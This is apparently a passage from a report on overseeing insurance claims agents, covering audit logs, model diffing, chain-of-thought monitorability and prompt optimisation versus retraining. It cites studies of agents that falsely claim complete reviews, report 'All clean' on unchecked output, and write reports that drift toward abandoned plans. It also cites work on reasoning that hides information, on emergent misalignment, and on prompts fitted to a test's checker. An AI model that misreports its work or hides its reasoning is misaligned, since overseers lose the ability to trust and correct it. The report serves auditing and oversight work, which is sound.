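The adherence figures are easy to misread, because an agent only has to call half the expected tools. If N is the set of tools a task should need and C the set the agent called, then

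coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|,

and a run counts as adherent if coverage is at least 0.5. Suppose a theft claim needs four tools, for checking the documents, opening the policy, checking a register of stolen cars and making the payment. An agent that checks the documents and pays has a coverage of 2/4, so it counts as following the procedure although it never opened the policy. The measure also ignores the order of the calls, their details and whether the agent used the results. Ordering rules like those in *AgentLTL* would catch a payment that comes before the policy check.

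When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the result reversed for the two models with the highest adherence. GLM fell from 87% to 84% with step-by-step delivery, and Kimi from 89% to 83%. They don't consider this stricter test reliable either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list which tools each case requires. When they derived the list from successful runs of one method, prompted or step-by-step, the other method looked worse. Ungrounded answers dropped under every definition for Ministral, but not for the larger models.

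The design itself also accounts for part of the improvement, because an agent that has to return a record for each step before it gets the next one has little opportunity to jump straight to an answer. The step-by-step version had two other advantages. It included extra advice that the prompt version lacked, such as treating an empty tool result as a success, and Schabert and Peters had corrected some procedures using records from step-by-step trial runs on the same tasks. They acknowledge both problems, but they don't report a version in which the agent receives short steps and can request any of them. Such a test would show whether the gain comes from shorter instructions or from the enforced order.

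The average also depends heavily on one procedure, detecting traffic spoofing, where Ministral's grounded accuracy rose from 6% to 64% and DeepSeek's from 9% to 68%. Across the other eleven procedures, weighted equally, Ministral gained just over one point and DeepSeek lost about five. Step-by-step delivery seems most useful for a procedure that the agent largely ignores when it is in the prompt. An insurer can check its existing agent's tool logs to see whether it has such a procedure.

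### Why a small model gained here

Ministral's improvement seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that a stack showing models only the active part of a program made two weak models do worse. Neither paper tests the other's design, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

The stack leaves the bookkeeping to the model, while Schabert and Peters's server only requires a record of the current step before releasing the next one. The server may therefore spare a small model work it does badly. However, bookkeeping didn't account for all the loss in Yu's tests, so this is at most part of the answer.

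Scoring probably explains some of the difference. SOPBench requires the right look-ups in an acceptable order, while Schabert and Peters required only half the expected tools. In Yu's test, 19 of GPT-4o-mini's 64 failures had the right final result and failed only because of the sequence of calls. If those runs counted as successes, its loss would shrink from 26 points to 11. Ministral 3 8B is also a different model from the two that did badly, and most of its gain came from one procedure. An insurer considering a small model should test it with the exact system it plans to use.

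### Who writes the record

The server in *One Step at a Time* moves on when the agent reports that it has finished a step. The record is therefore the agent's own account, and the design doesn't stop an agent from reporting a policy check it never made. Schabert and Peters avoided this problem in their measurements by counting the tool calls in the software's log. An officer who reads only the step records wouldn't have that log to check them against.

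Agents often claim to have done more than they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service. The files fitted into each model's context window, and a file counted as covered if one line unique to it had reached the model. The agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those runs the agent claimed its review was complete, in 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in only 152 did it admit the gap.

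Claude Opus 5 covered every file in 39 of its 100 runs, admitted in 25 that its review was incomplete, and falsely claimed a complete review in 36. Agents that made such false claims missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. The step "check every document in the file" in a claims routine is similar, although the task as a whole is different.

A report can also mislead without inventing anything. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a program to check code for errors. The agent filtered the output down to one line, which gave the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). It then reported "All clean", although the line showed only that the program had run, not that the code was free of errors. A claims agent could write "policy checked" after a look-up that returned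 an error message.

Reports from ordinary work leave out most of what agents do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with their tool logs in thousands of real programming sessions. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. The figure is low partly because the method matches each claim to at most one action, so "edited twelve files" counts once, and partly because a useful summary has to leave things out. More worrying for an auditor, when agents departed from their original plan, their reports drifted towards it. A claims agent that planned to open the policy but skipped that step could leave a report that fits the plan.

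Having another model compare the report with the log may not solve this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of those 99 claims and the human reader only 36, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

An insurer should therefore take its evidence from sources the agent can't edit. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) does this in its tests by recording every tool call, data access and message between components, along with the state of the system before and after the run. Schabert and Peters's server could use the same kind of log to check, before releasing the settlement step, that the agent had called `open_policy` with the right policy number and received a result. The agent's own record would still help explain why the agent thought the policy covered the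 loss, which a tool log doesn't show.

### Testing a trained model

A model that has learned the claims routine from examples may run with a one-line prompt, so the officer learns very little by reading it. The officer can still read the flowchart and the training conversations to see what the developers tried to teach, but can't tell from them what the model learned.

The simplest way to find out whether an agent uses a fact is to give it pairs of test cases that differ only in that fact. For example, an insurer could run 200 stolen-car claims twice, once with a valid policy and once with a lapsed one. If the agent pays just as often either way, it isn't using whether the policy is valid. The test works even if the agent makes no tool calls, as long as it can find the relevant fact somewhere. It also works for an agent with a written procedure.

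Tests like this only cover problems that someone thought of. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) starts from that limitation and compares ways to find unexpected differences between two models. In one approach, a language model describes in plain words how their behaviour differs. An improved version of this approach did about as well as a method that examines features inside the models. After each retraining, an insurer could run the old and new versions on the same few hundred claims and have a language model list the differences. A claims handler would still need to check the list against the conversations.

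### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can also compare a model's internal computations before and after fine-tuning, which they call model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to the version control systems that show programmers what has changed in their code. But programmers can see the exact lines that changed, and Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that changes in a model's weights generally can't be read that way. The rank of a weight update, which the i14 group measured, describes how spread out the change is but not what the model learned.

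It is easier to get readable information from activations, the numbers that a model computes in each layer as it processes text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 pieces of unrelated text to a model before and after fine-tuning. At each position j, they calculated

δⱼ = hⱼ(after) − hⱼ(before),

where h stands for the activations in the middle layer, and averaged the difference over all the texts. They needed only the first five tokens of each text. One technique then translated the average difference into words. Another added an enlarged version of it to the model's activations while the model was writing, which made the output resemble the training data. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its words included "culinary", and when the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista,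 it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

Minder and colleagues tested this on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. An agent built on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained for. With the activation results and up to five questions to the models, it identified the general purpose in 91% of cases, compared with 39% without the activation results, even with 50 questions. The agent had more trouble with details, and only 30% of the descriptions that used the activation results earned one of the top two grades, compared with 1% of those that didn't.

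The traces depend on how narrow the training is. When the researchers mixed the training material with an equal amount of unrelated text, no version of the agent reached an average grade above 2 out of 5. Broad training of the kind used to make chat assistants left little or no trace. Fine-tuning a small model only on insurance conversations would probably leave clear traces, but training it on many kinds of work might not.

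Later methods work better on mixed data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the models' output scores. For each possible next token v after a text x, it calculates Δᵛ(x) = ℓ(after) − ℓ(before), where ℓ is the score the model gives that token. It then counts which tokens most often show the largest increases across many texts. The method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training material. On a model with deliberately planted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases. A variant can sort the words by topic when a model has learned several things.

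Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, look inside the model for features that cause the new behaviour. They report success on ten test models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. However, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, it can be hard to show that a feature comes from the fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues instead train models to describe in words how fine-tuning has changed them, and have shown that this works in two trial settings.

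For the claims model, these methods might reveal words such as "policy", "theft" and "settlement", or an unintended tendency, such as always offering a rental car. That would help an officer who doesn't know what a supplier trained into a model. But a list of words doesn't show whether the model opens the policy before or after making an offer. The published tests mostly concern topics, facts and biases, and none recovers the order of steps in a procedure.

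### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. This is the most readable evidence an auditor has of why an agent made a decision, and it sometimes exposes a violation directly. In the purchasing test by Okamoto and colleagues, the models broke the rule more than 6,000 times and mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning in 96% of those cases, so an auditor could have found most violations by searching for mentions of it. The share of violations in which the model didn't mention the rule ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models. It was highest for two of the models that followed the rule most often, so a reliable model isn't necessarily easy to audit.

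Reasoning can also give the wrong explanation for a decision. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if it matches the computation the model performed, and lists three ways it can be unfaithful. The model may justify a decision after making it. The text may help the model compute an answer without describing how it does so. Or the model may hide information in text that seems to be about something else. A claims agent that approves nearly every theft claim out of habit could write a sensible paragraph about coverage each time. Fine-tuning can add other errors. The models trained by Liu, He and colleagues cited a guide that was no longer in their prompt.

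An auditor may not need complete faithfulness if the reasoning reliably contains the signs of a violation. Researchers call this monitorability, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence of faithfulness isn't evidence of monitorability, or the reverse. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor because they leave out important factors. It also reports large differences between model families. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more closely. If so, written reasoning may be a weaker guide to the behavior of the small models that companies fine-tune for a single procedure.

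Developers now publish some information about this. *Transparency Disclosures* draws on the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and on Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, and mentions an outside evaluation of 18 leading models. An insurer should look for test results on the exact model it uses, and repeat the test after fine-tuning. It should also check whether it will receive the model's full reasoning. Only 11.5% of the programming sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, and that text was typically 40 characters long, which suggests it was a summary.

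### Listing the steps of a trained model

No current method can turn a model's weights into a readable list of the steps it will take. The closest substitute is a record of its past steps, which an insurer can compile from tool logs. Suppose the insurer runs the agent on 500 theft claims. In 440, the agent checks the documents, opens the policy and then pays. In 45, it opens the policy before checking the documents, and in 15 it pays without opening the policy. The insurer can read the conversations behind those 15 and decide whether to retrain the model or block such payments in the tool.

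The list covers only those 500 claims. A shortcut that the agent takes once in a thousand claims has about a 60% chance of not appearing, and a new kind of claim may lead to a path that nobody has recorded. The method also requires the agent to use tools, so it can't help with a model that handles the whole claim in conversation, like the ones in the i14 tests. To recognise the 15 runs as wrong, the officer has to know that the policy check comes before payment, so she needs a written version of the procedure even if the agent never receives one.

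## Revising the procedure

Suppose the insurer decides to require a key statement for every car theft claim. This is a signed form on which the customer states where each key was when the car disappeared. Human handlers can start asking for it as soon as they get an email about the change. The work needed to update an agent depends on whether its claims procedure is written into a prompt or scaffold, or trained into the model.

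### One new document for theft claims

| | Procedure in a skill file | Procedure trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Make the change | Add the form to the theft list in the document-checking script and to the text on stolen vehicles | Add the form to the flowchart, and remove or rewrite the old theft conversations |
| Before testing | Nothing more to do | Generate new conversations and retrain |
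| Test | Run the test claims | Run the test claims |
| Start using it | Save the files | Put the new model on the server |

Both versions need to be tested on the same claims: thefts with a signed form, an unsigned form and no form; a stolen phone that doesn't need the form; and a sample of ordinary claims whose outcomes shouldn't change. Dennis and colleagues put the whole retraining cycle at 30 to 50 minutes, so time isn't the main obstacle.

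The most likely mistake when revising the skill file is to leave in an old rule that contradicts the new one. If the text on stolen vehicles still contains the line "the police report completes the file", the agent has two conflicting rules and can't tell which is newer.

When a procedure is trained into the model, the old rule can remain in the training data. Suppose 300 old conversations show the agent accepting a theft file once the police report arrives, and the insurer adds 100 that include the key statement. Three quarters of the theft examples then still follow the old rule. Putting the new rule in the trained model's prompt is a poor stopgap, as the experiment with artificial policies showed.

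### How GEPA revises a prompt

The insurer knew exactly what to change here. Often an organisation has only a pile of failed runs and has to work out what rule would have prevented them. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate this for prompts. For the claims agent, their method would work like this:

1. The software starts with the current prompt as its only candidate. It divides past claims into a training set, which supplies examples to learn from, and a validation set for scoring candidates.
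2. It picks a candidate and runs it on a few training claims.
3. A feedback function gives each run a score and, where possible, a comment such as "approved without the key statement".
4. A language model reads the prompt, the trajectories, the scores and the comments. It works out in words what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
5. The software runs the new version on the same few claims and discards it unless it scores better.
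6. If it does score better, the software tests it on the whole validation set and adds it to the candidates.
7. When the budget of trial runs is spent, the software returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

GEPA stands for Genetic-Pareto, and "Pareto" refers to how it chooses a candidate in step 2. It keeps each prompt that has the top score on at least one validation claim, unless another prompt scores at least as well on every claim and better on at least one. It then picks one of the remaining prompts at random, favouring those with the top score on more claims. GEPA can therefore still build on a prompt that is mediocre overall but handles thefts better than any other. On four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the software always revised the candidate with the best average.

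### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, by 6% on average and up to 20% across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. They made this comparison with one model, Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 runs for each task:

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several sources) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
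| HoVer (checking claims against several sources) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The 6% is a difference in percentage points, and most of it comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, GEPA's average lead is about 0.7 points. GRPO won on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so the six-point gap could be due to chance. The figure of 35 is also a best case. It comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its winning prompt after 678 runs but used 3,593 in total. Across all six tasks, GEPA's full budget was about a sixth of GRPO's.

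GEPA also received richer feedback than GRPO, because its language model could read why a run failed while GRPO received only a number. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a prompt optimiser may win such comparisons because of richer feedback rather than because text is a better place to store a lesson. It also cites a study in which GRPO did better on some tasks and a simple prompt search did better on others. The richer feedback is still an advantage for an insurer, because a handler's note on why a decision was wrong can go straight into GEPA.

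### Later tests of prompt optimisation

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested the official GEPA software on two newer models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. It helped neither model on HotpotQA, the task with the largest gain in the original study. In that study, the system had to write its own search queries, and GEPA improved the instructions for writing them. Giummarra and colleagues instead gave the models the relevant paragraphs, so there was less for a better prompt to improve.

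Weak agents may not learn good rules from their own failures. *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on text games. Short rules written by people raised the success rate from 15.6% to 20.6%. In a separate test, GEPA raised it from 18.8% to 20.0%, a gain that could be due to chance (95% interval −3.1 to 5.6 points). Ray and Goyal also read 32 rules that a simpler method had learned from the agents' runs. Seven were sound, nine were too general to be useful, and 16 were shortcuts, wrong or malformed. The same small model played the games and wrote the revisions, so a stronger model might have written better ones.

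Sometimes the search finds no improvement. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to look for a prompt that would make Qwen3-8B endorse a user's actions only when people would. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had not found a prompt better than the original. The paper's own method trains the model instead.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, offer an explanation for these uneven results. They take N prompts, let the model answer one problem M times with each, and ask how much the measured scores will vary between prompts. If pₙ is the true success rate with prompt n and p̄ is the average of these rates, the expected variance is

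((N − 1) / N²) × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ) / M + (1 / N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)².

The first part is noise, because a model's answers vary from run to run, and the second is the real difference between the prompts. Suppose two prompts have true success rates of 40% and 50%, and the software runs each 20 times. The noise is then about 0.006 and the real difference is 0.0025, so the software could easily pick the worse prompt. With 100 runs each, the noise falls to about 0.001.

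Gao and colleagues found large real differences between prompts on IFBench and small ones on AIME. Different prompts also worked best on different AIME problems, so adding more problems made the prompts look more alike. With Qwen3-4B, GEPA improved scores on IFBench but not on AIME. By this reasoning, a rule about key statements suits prompt optimisation because it changes the outcome of every incomplete theft file. Advice on spotting inflated repair estimates may suit it less, since it may help with one claim and mislead the agent on the next.

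### Choosing an edit without fooling yourself

Someone who tries many versions of a prompt on the same test claims will probably find one that looks better by luck. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the size of this effect. If none of k versions is really better than the original, the best of them will still appear to gain about

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where n is the number of test cases and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the new and old scores on each case. With 20 versions, 50 claims and a σ of 0.24, the apparent gain is about 8 points. This is a rough guide, because versions of the same prompt resemble each other.

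SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits skill files, raised DeepSeek's score by 6 points on the 50 problems it used to choose between edits, but by only 0.4 points on new problems. With Qwen on HotpotQA, an edit raised the score by 15.6 points during selection but lowered it by 3.2 on new questions. An insurer should therefore test an edit on claims set aside for that purpose and not used to write or choose it.

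A revised prompt can also break answers that were previously correct, even when the average score barely changes. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine ways of revising a prompt with Qwen3.5-9B and counted the answers that changed. Showing the model only its failures raised accuracy on LiveBench-Math from 34.0% to 67.7%. On 150 graduate-level science questions, however, the percentages imply that the new prompt fixed 14 answers and broke 19. When the model revised its IFBench prompt without seeing any examples, it broke 11 of the 26 answers that had been fully correct and fixed 11 others, and the average score barely changed.

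Some answers would have changed even with the old prompt, because models vary from run to run. But an insurer that compares only averages could miss that a new wording improves answers on theft claims while making those on flood claims worse. It should compare the old and new results claim by claim, and have a handler look at the ones that got worse.

### Learning from the same runs as text and as weights

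*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares learning through the prompt with learning through the weights on equal terms. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B worked through 109 tasks in four environments, including fixing bugs in one code repository and faulty queries to one database. The score counted only the 16 attempts the agent made at each task before learning from it. After those attempts, the researchers put records of past attempts in the prompt, trained a LoRA correction with GRPO, or did both.

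Average success was 28.8% without any learning and 37.0% with GRPO. The best way of choosing past attempts for the prompt reached 49.4%, and adding GRPO raised that to 51.6%. This last gain is small enough to be due to chance, but adding GRPO helped with all four ways of choosing attempts, by up to 6.3 points. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has extra hints, did slightly worse on its own than no learning.

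The prompts contained raw records of earlier attempts rather than edited rules, so this result is only indirect evidence about revising a procedure. The streams of tasks were also short. In the longest, which had 44 database tasks, training with GRPO alone (33.1%) did about as well as putting past attempts in the prompt (32.7%). Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, on a different kind of task, in which training beat learning from the prompt.

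Agents with past attempts in their prompts as examples tended to skip checks. In the database tasks, they increasingly submitted a query without trying it first, and adding GRPO restored most of the checking. Another task was to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. One agent with past attempts in its prompt asked each of the three roommates for $31.25 and submitted without looking at the requests again. An agent that also had GRPO training asked for the correct $29.75 and read all three requests back before submitting. The study doesn't show that the extra checks caused the higher scores. Still, an insurer that gives its agent old claims as examples should check the tool logs to see whether the agent still opens the policy for every claim.

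*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen et al., 2026) combines GEPA with reinforcement learning more closely. Every few training steps, GEPA updates a small set of prompts for the current version of the model, and the model then trains using those prompts. The prompts are meant to hold what is specific to the task, so that the weights don't have to change as much.

The combination matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in about a third of the training steps on two tasks, and in about 70% of them on mathematics. It also seemed likely to level off at higher scores, estimated from curves fitted to the results as 47.4% against 43.0% for predicting the output of code, 49.2% against 46.4% for mathematics and 25.0% against 17.3% for difficult fact checking. Agrawal is also a joint first author of this paper, which is more cautious about prompts than *GEPA* was and states that optimising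 the prompt alone typically can't match what training can achieve.

### Whether an optimised prompt stays readable

GEPA writes prompts in ordinary English, but they can get long. For one step of the HotpotQA system, it turned a single sentence into about a page of advice with headings, examples and lessons from earlier runs. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA expanded a reviewer's instructions from 358 to 1,599 tokens and raised accuracy on two kinds of test by 1.5 and 2.8 points. Agrawal and colleagues point out that GEPA's prompts are still up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, an optimiser that fills the prompt with worked examples.

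Repeated optimisation makes the problem worse. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a GEPA prompt that grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Much of the new text was lessons about individual test tasks, with exact file paths, error messages and phrases the checking program looked for. Anyone who reads all 195 lines can see that the prompt is partly fitted to the test, which would be much harder to notice in a trained model.

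Automatic optimisation is still uncommon. In the production survey, Pan and colleagues found that 9% of deployed systems used a prompt optimiser, and only one of the 20 teams they interviewed had explored one. Teams preferred methods they could control and interpret. An insurer could get much of the benefit by treating GEPA's output as a draft. A handler could pick out the three or four useful rules, add them to the claims skill by hand and test the result.

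### What retraining does to the rest of the model

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on one can make it worse at others. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) notes that full fine-tuning can interfere with abilities a model already has. This happened to the Llama model that got worse at online shopping after training on household tasks.

Training can also make a model harder to train again. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone and then tried to teach it fact checking. Its accuracy on the new task fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there through step 400. A model that had learned mathematics with the combined method learned fact checking almost as well as a fresh one. When the first subject was physics, the gap was much smaller. Reinforcement learning alone scored 19.9% and the combined method 24.2%.

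The combined method also kept the model closer to its original behaviour, with up to 70% less divergence at the same score, but both methods did about equally well on tests from other fields. For an insurer that changes its rules several times a year, the safest approach is probably to retrain the original model each time on a complete, up-to-date set of conversations, instead of training the previous version further.

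The most surprising side effect is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect nearly vanished when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, even in a model with half a billion parameters, and even when training with a rank-1 LoRA.

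Ordinary claims conversations are much less likely to cause this, but they can contain similar examples, such as the unchecked confirmations of cover in the i14 training data. No study here tests whether such examples make a model less honest elsewhere. An insurer can check this cheaply by asking the model a few hundred unrelated questions before and after each retraining.

### When rules pile up in the prompt

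Editing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but old and new text can interfere with each other. In *When Context Changes* (2026), models received several updates to the same value and then had to give the current one. They often gave an old value but had no trouble with equally long texts without updates, so the problem was competition between versions and not simply length. Measurements inside the models could often recover the current value even when the answer was wrong.

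This is a reason to put the key statement in the existing document list instead of adding "from now on, theft claims also need…" at the end of the file. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) describes software that does this kind of maintenance automatically, revising stored lessons that have become outdated or too general. The paper reports that it outperformed raw records, other memory systems and prompt optimisation on three benchmarks.

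A useful rule can also do harm if it is always in the prompt. *Sentry* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose prompt always included rules for recovering from mistakes. After finding a suitable product, the agent kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything. It did better when the software showed it the same rules only after something had gone wrong. In the claims skill, advice for when the policy database is down could go in a separate file that the agent opens when a look-up fails.

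Even harmless text can make a model misapply a strict instruction. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse, to search for prompt additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail AIME problems. The resulting prompt included irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer. GEPA had searched for the worst case, so ordinary clutter should reduce accuracy far less. None of these studies measures how compliance changes as a company's list of rules grows from, say, 20 to 200.

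### Who can make a change and undo it

A claims lawyer can edit a skill file herself. To change a trained model, she has to explain the rule to an engineer who has the training data and the computers, and then wait for the new version. That makes the text easier to keep up to date, but also easier to break. Someone who can add a key statement in two minutes can also delete the payment limit in two minutes. Software teams handle this with version control, which records every change and lets a second person approve it first:

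```
  Documents for a stolen vehicle
    - police report
+   - signed key statement (thefts from 1 November)
```

The plus sign marks the new line. The record also shows who added it and when, and why if the author writes a good note. If the agent starts demanding key statements for stolen bicycles, the insurer can remove that line and keep every other change.

An insurer can go back to an older trained model almost as quickly, provided it has kept the old weights. But if the same retraining introduced the key statement and improved the refusal letters, going back undoes both. To keep the better letters without the key statement, the insurer has to correct the training data and train again. It should therefore store the flowchart, the conversations and the training settings with every version of the weights.

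Rules that software has learned need the same care, because one bad rule can affect many later claims. Ray and Goyal recommend recording where each rule came from, restricting what an update may change, testing protected behaviour before release and making sure the change can be undone. For the claims agent, protected behaviour would include never paying before opening the policy. Each claim's log should also record which model handled it and under which version of the procedure. Otherwise, if an agent didn't ask for a key statement, an auditor can't tell whether it broke the rule or handled the claim before the rule took effect.

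### When the underlying model is replaced

A procedure can stop working when the model changes, even if nobody has edited it. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed reported this problem with both prompts and fine-tuned models, and they found the fine-tuned models costly to retrain. Models can also respond very differently to the same wording. For example, Claude Opus 5 usually followed the rule about comment markers in code, but gpt-oss-120b rarely did.

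Prompts can still work quite well on a model they weren't written for. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the unchanged prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B. Its average over the six tasks rose from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts optimised for it. Most of the benefit came from the same few tasks as before, and the gain on LiveBench-Math was only about one point. Gao and colleagues also found that prompts optimised for a model with 4 billion parameters helped a larger one from the same family. Both studies moved prompts to a stronger model, as most upgrades do, so they don't show what happens when a company switches to a cheaper one.

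Trained weights can't be carried over to a different model in this way, whether they come from a LoRA correction or from full fine-tuning. But an insurer that has kept the flowchart and the training conversations can train the new model on them. For a small model, the computing cost is modest, and most of the work is probably checking the result.

An insurer that runs its own model does control when this happens, because it can keep using its copy of the weights, whereas a company that rents a model may have to move when the provider retires it. In either case, the insurer can run its full set of test claims on the new model while the old one continues to serve customers, and switch only after a handler has reviewed the claims with different results.
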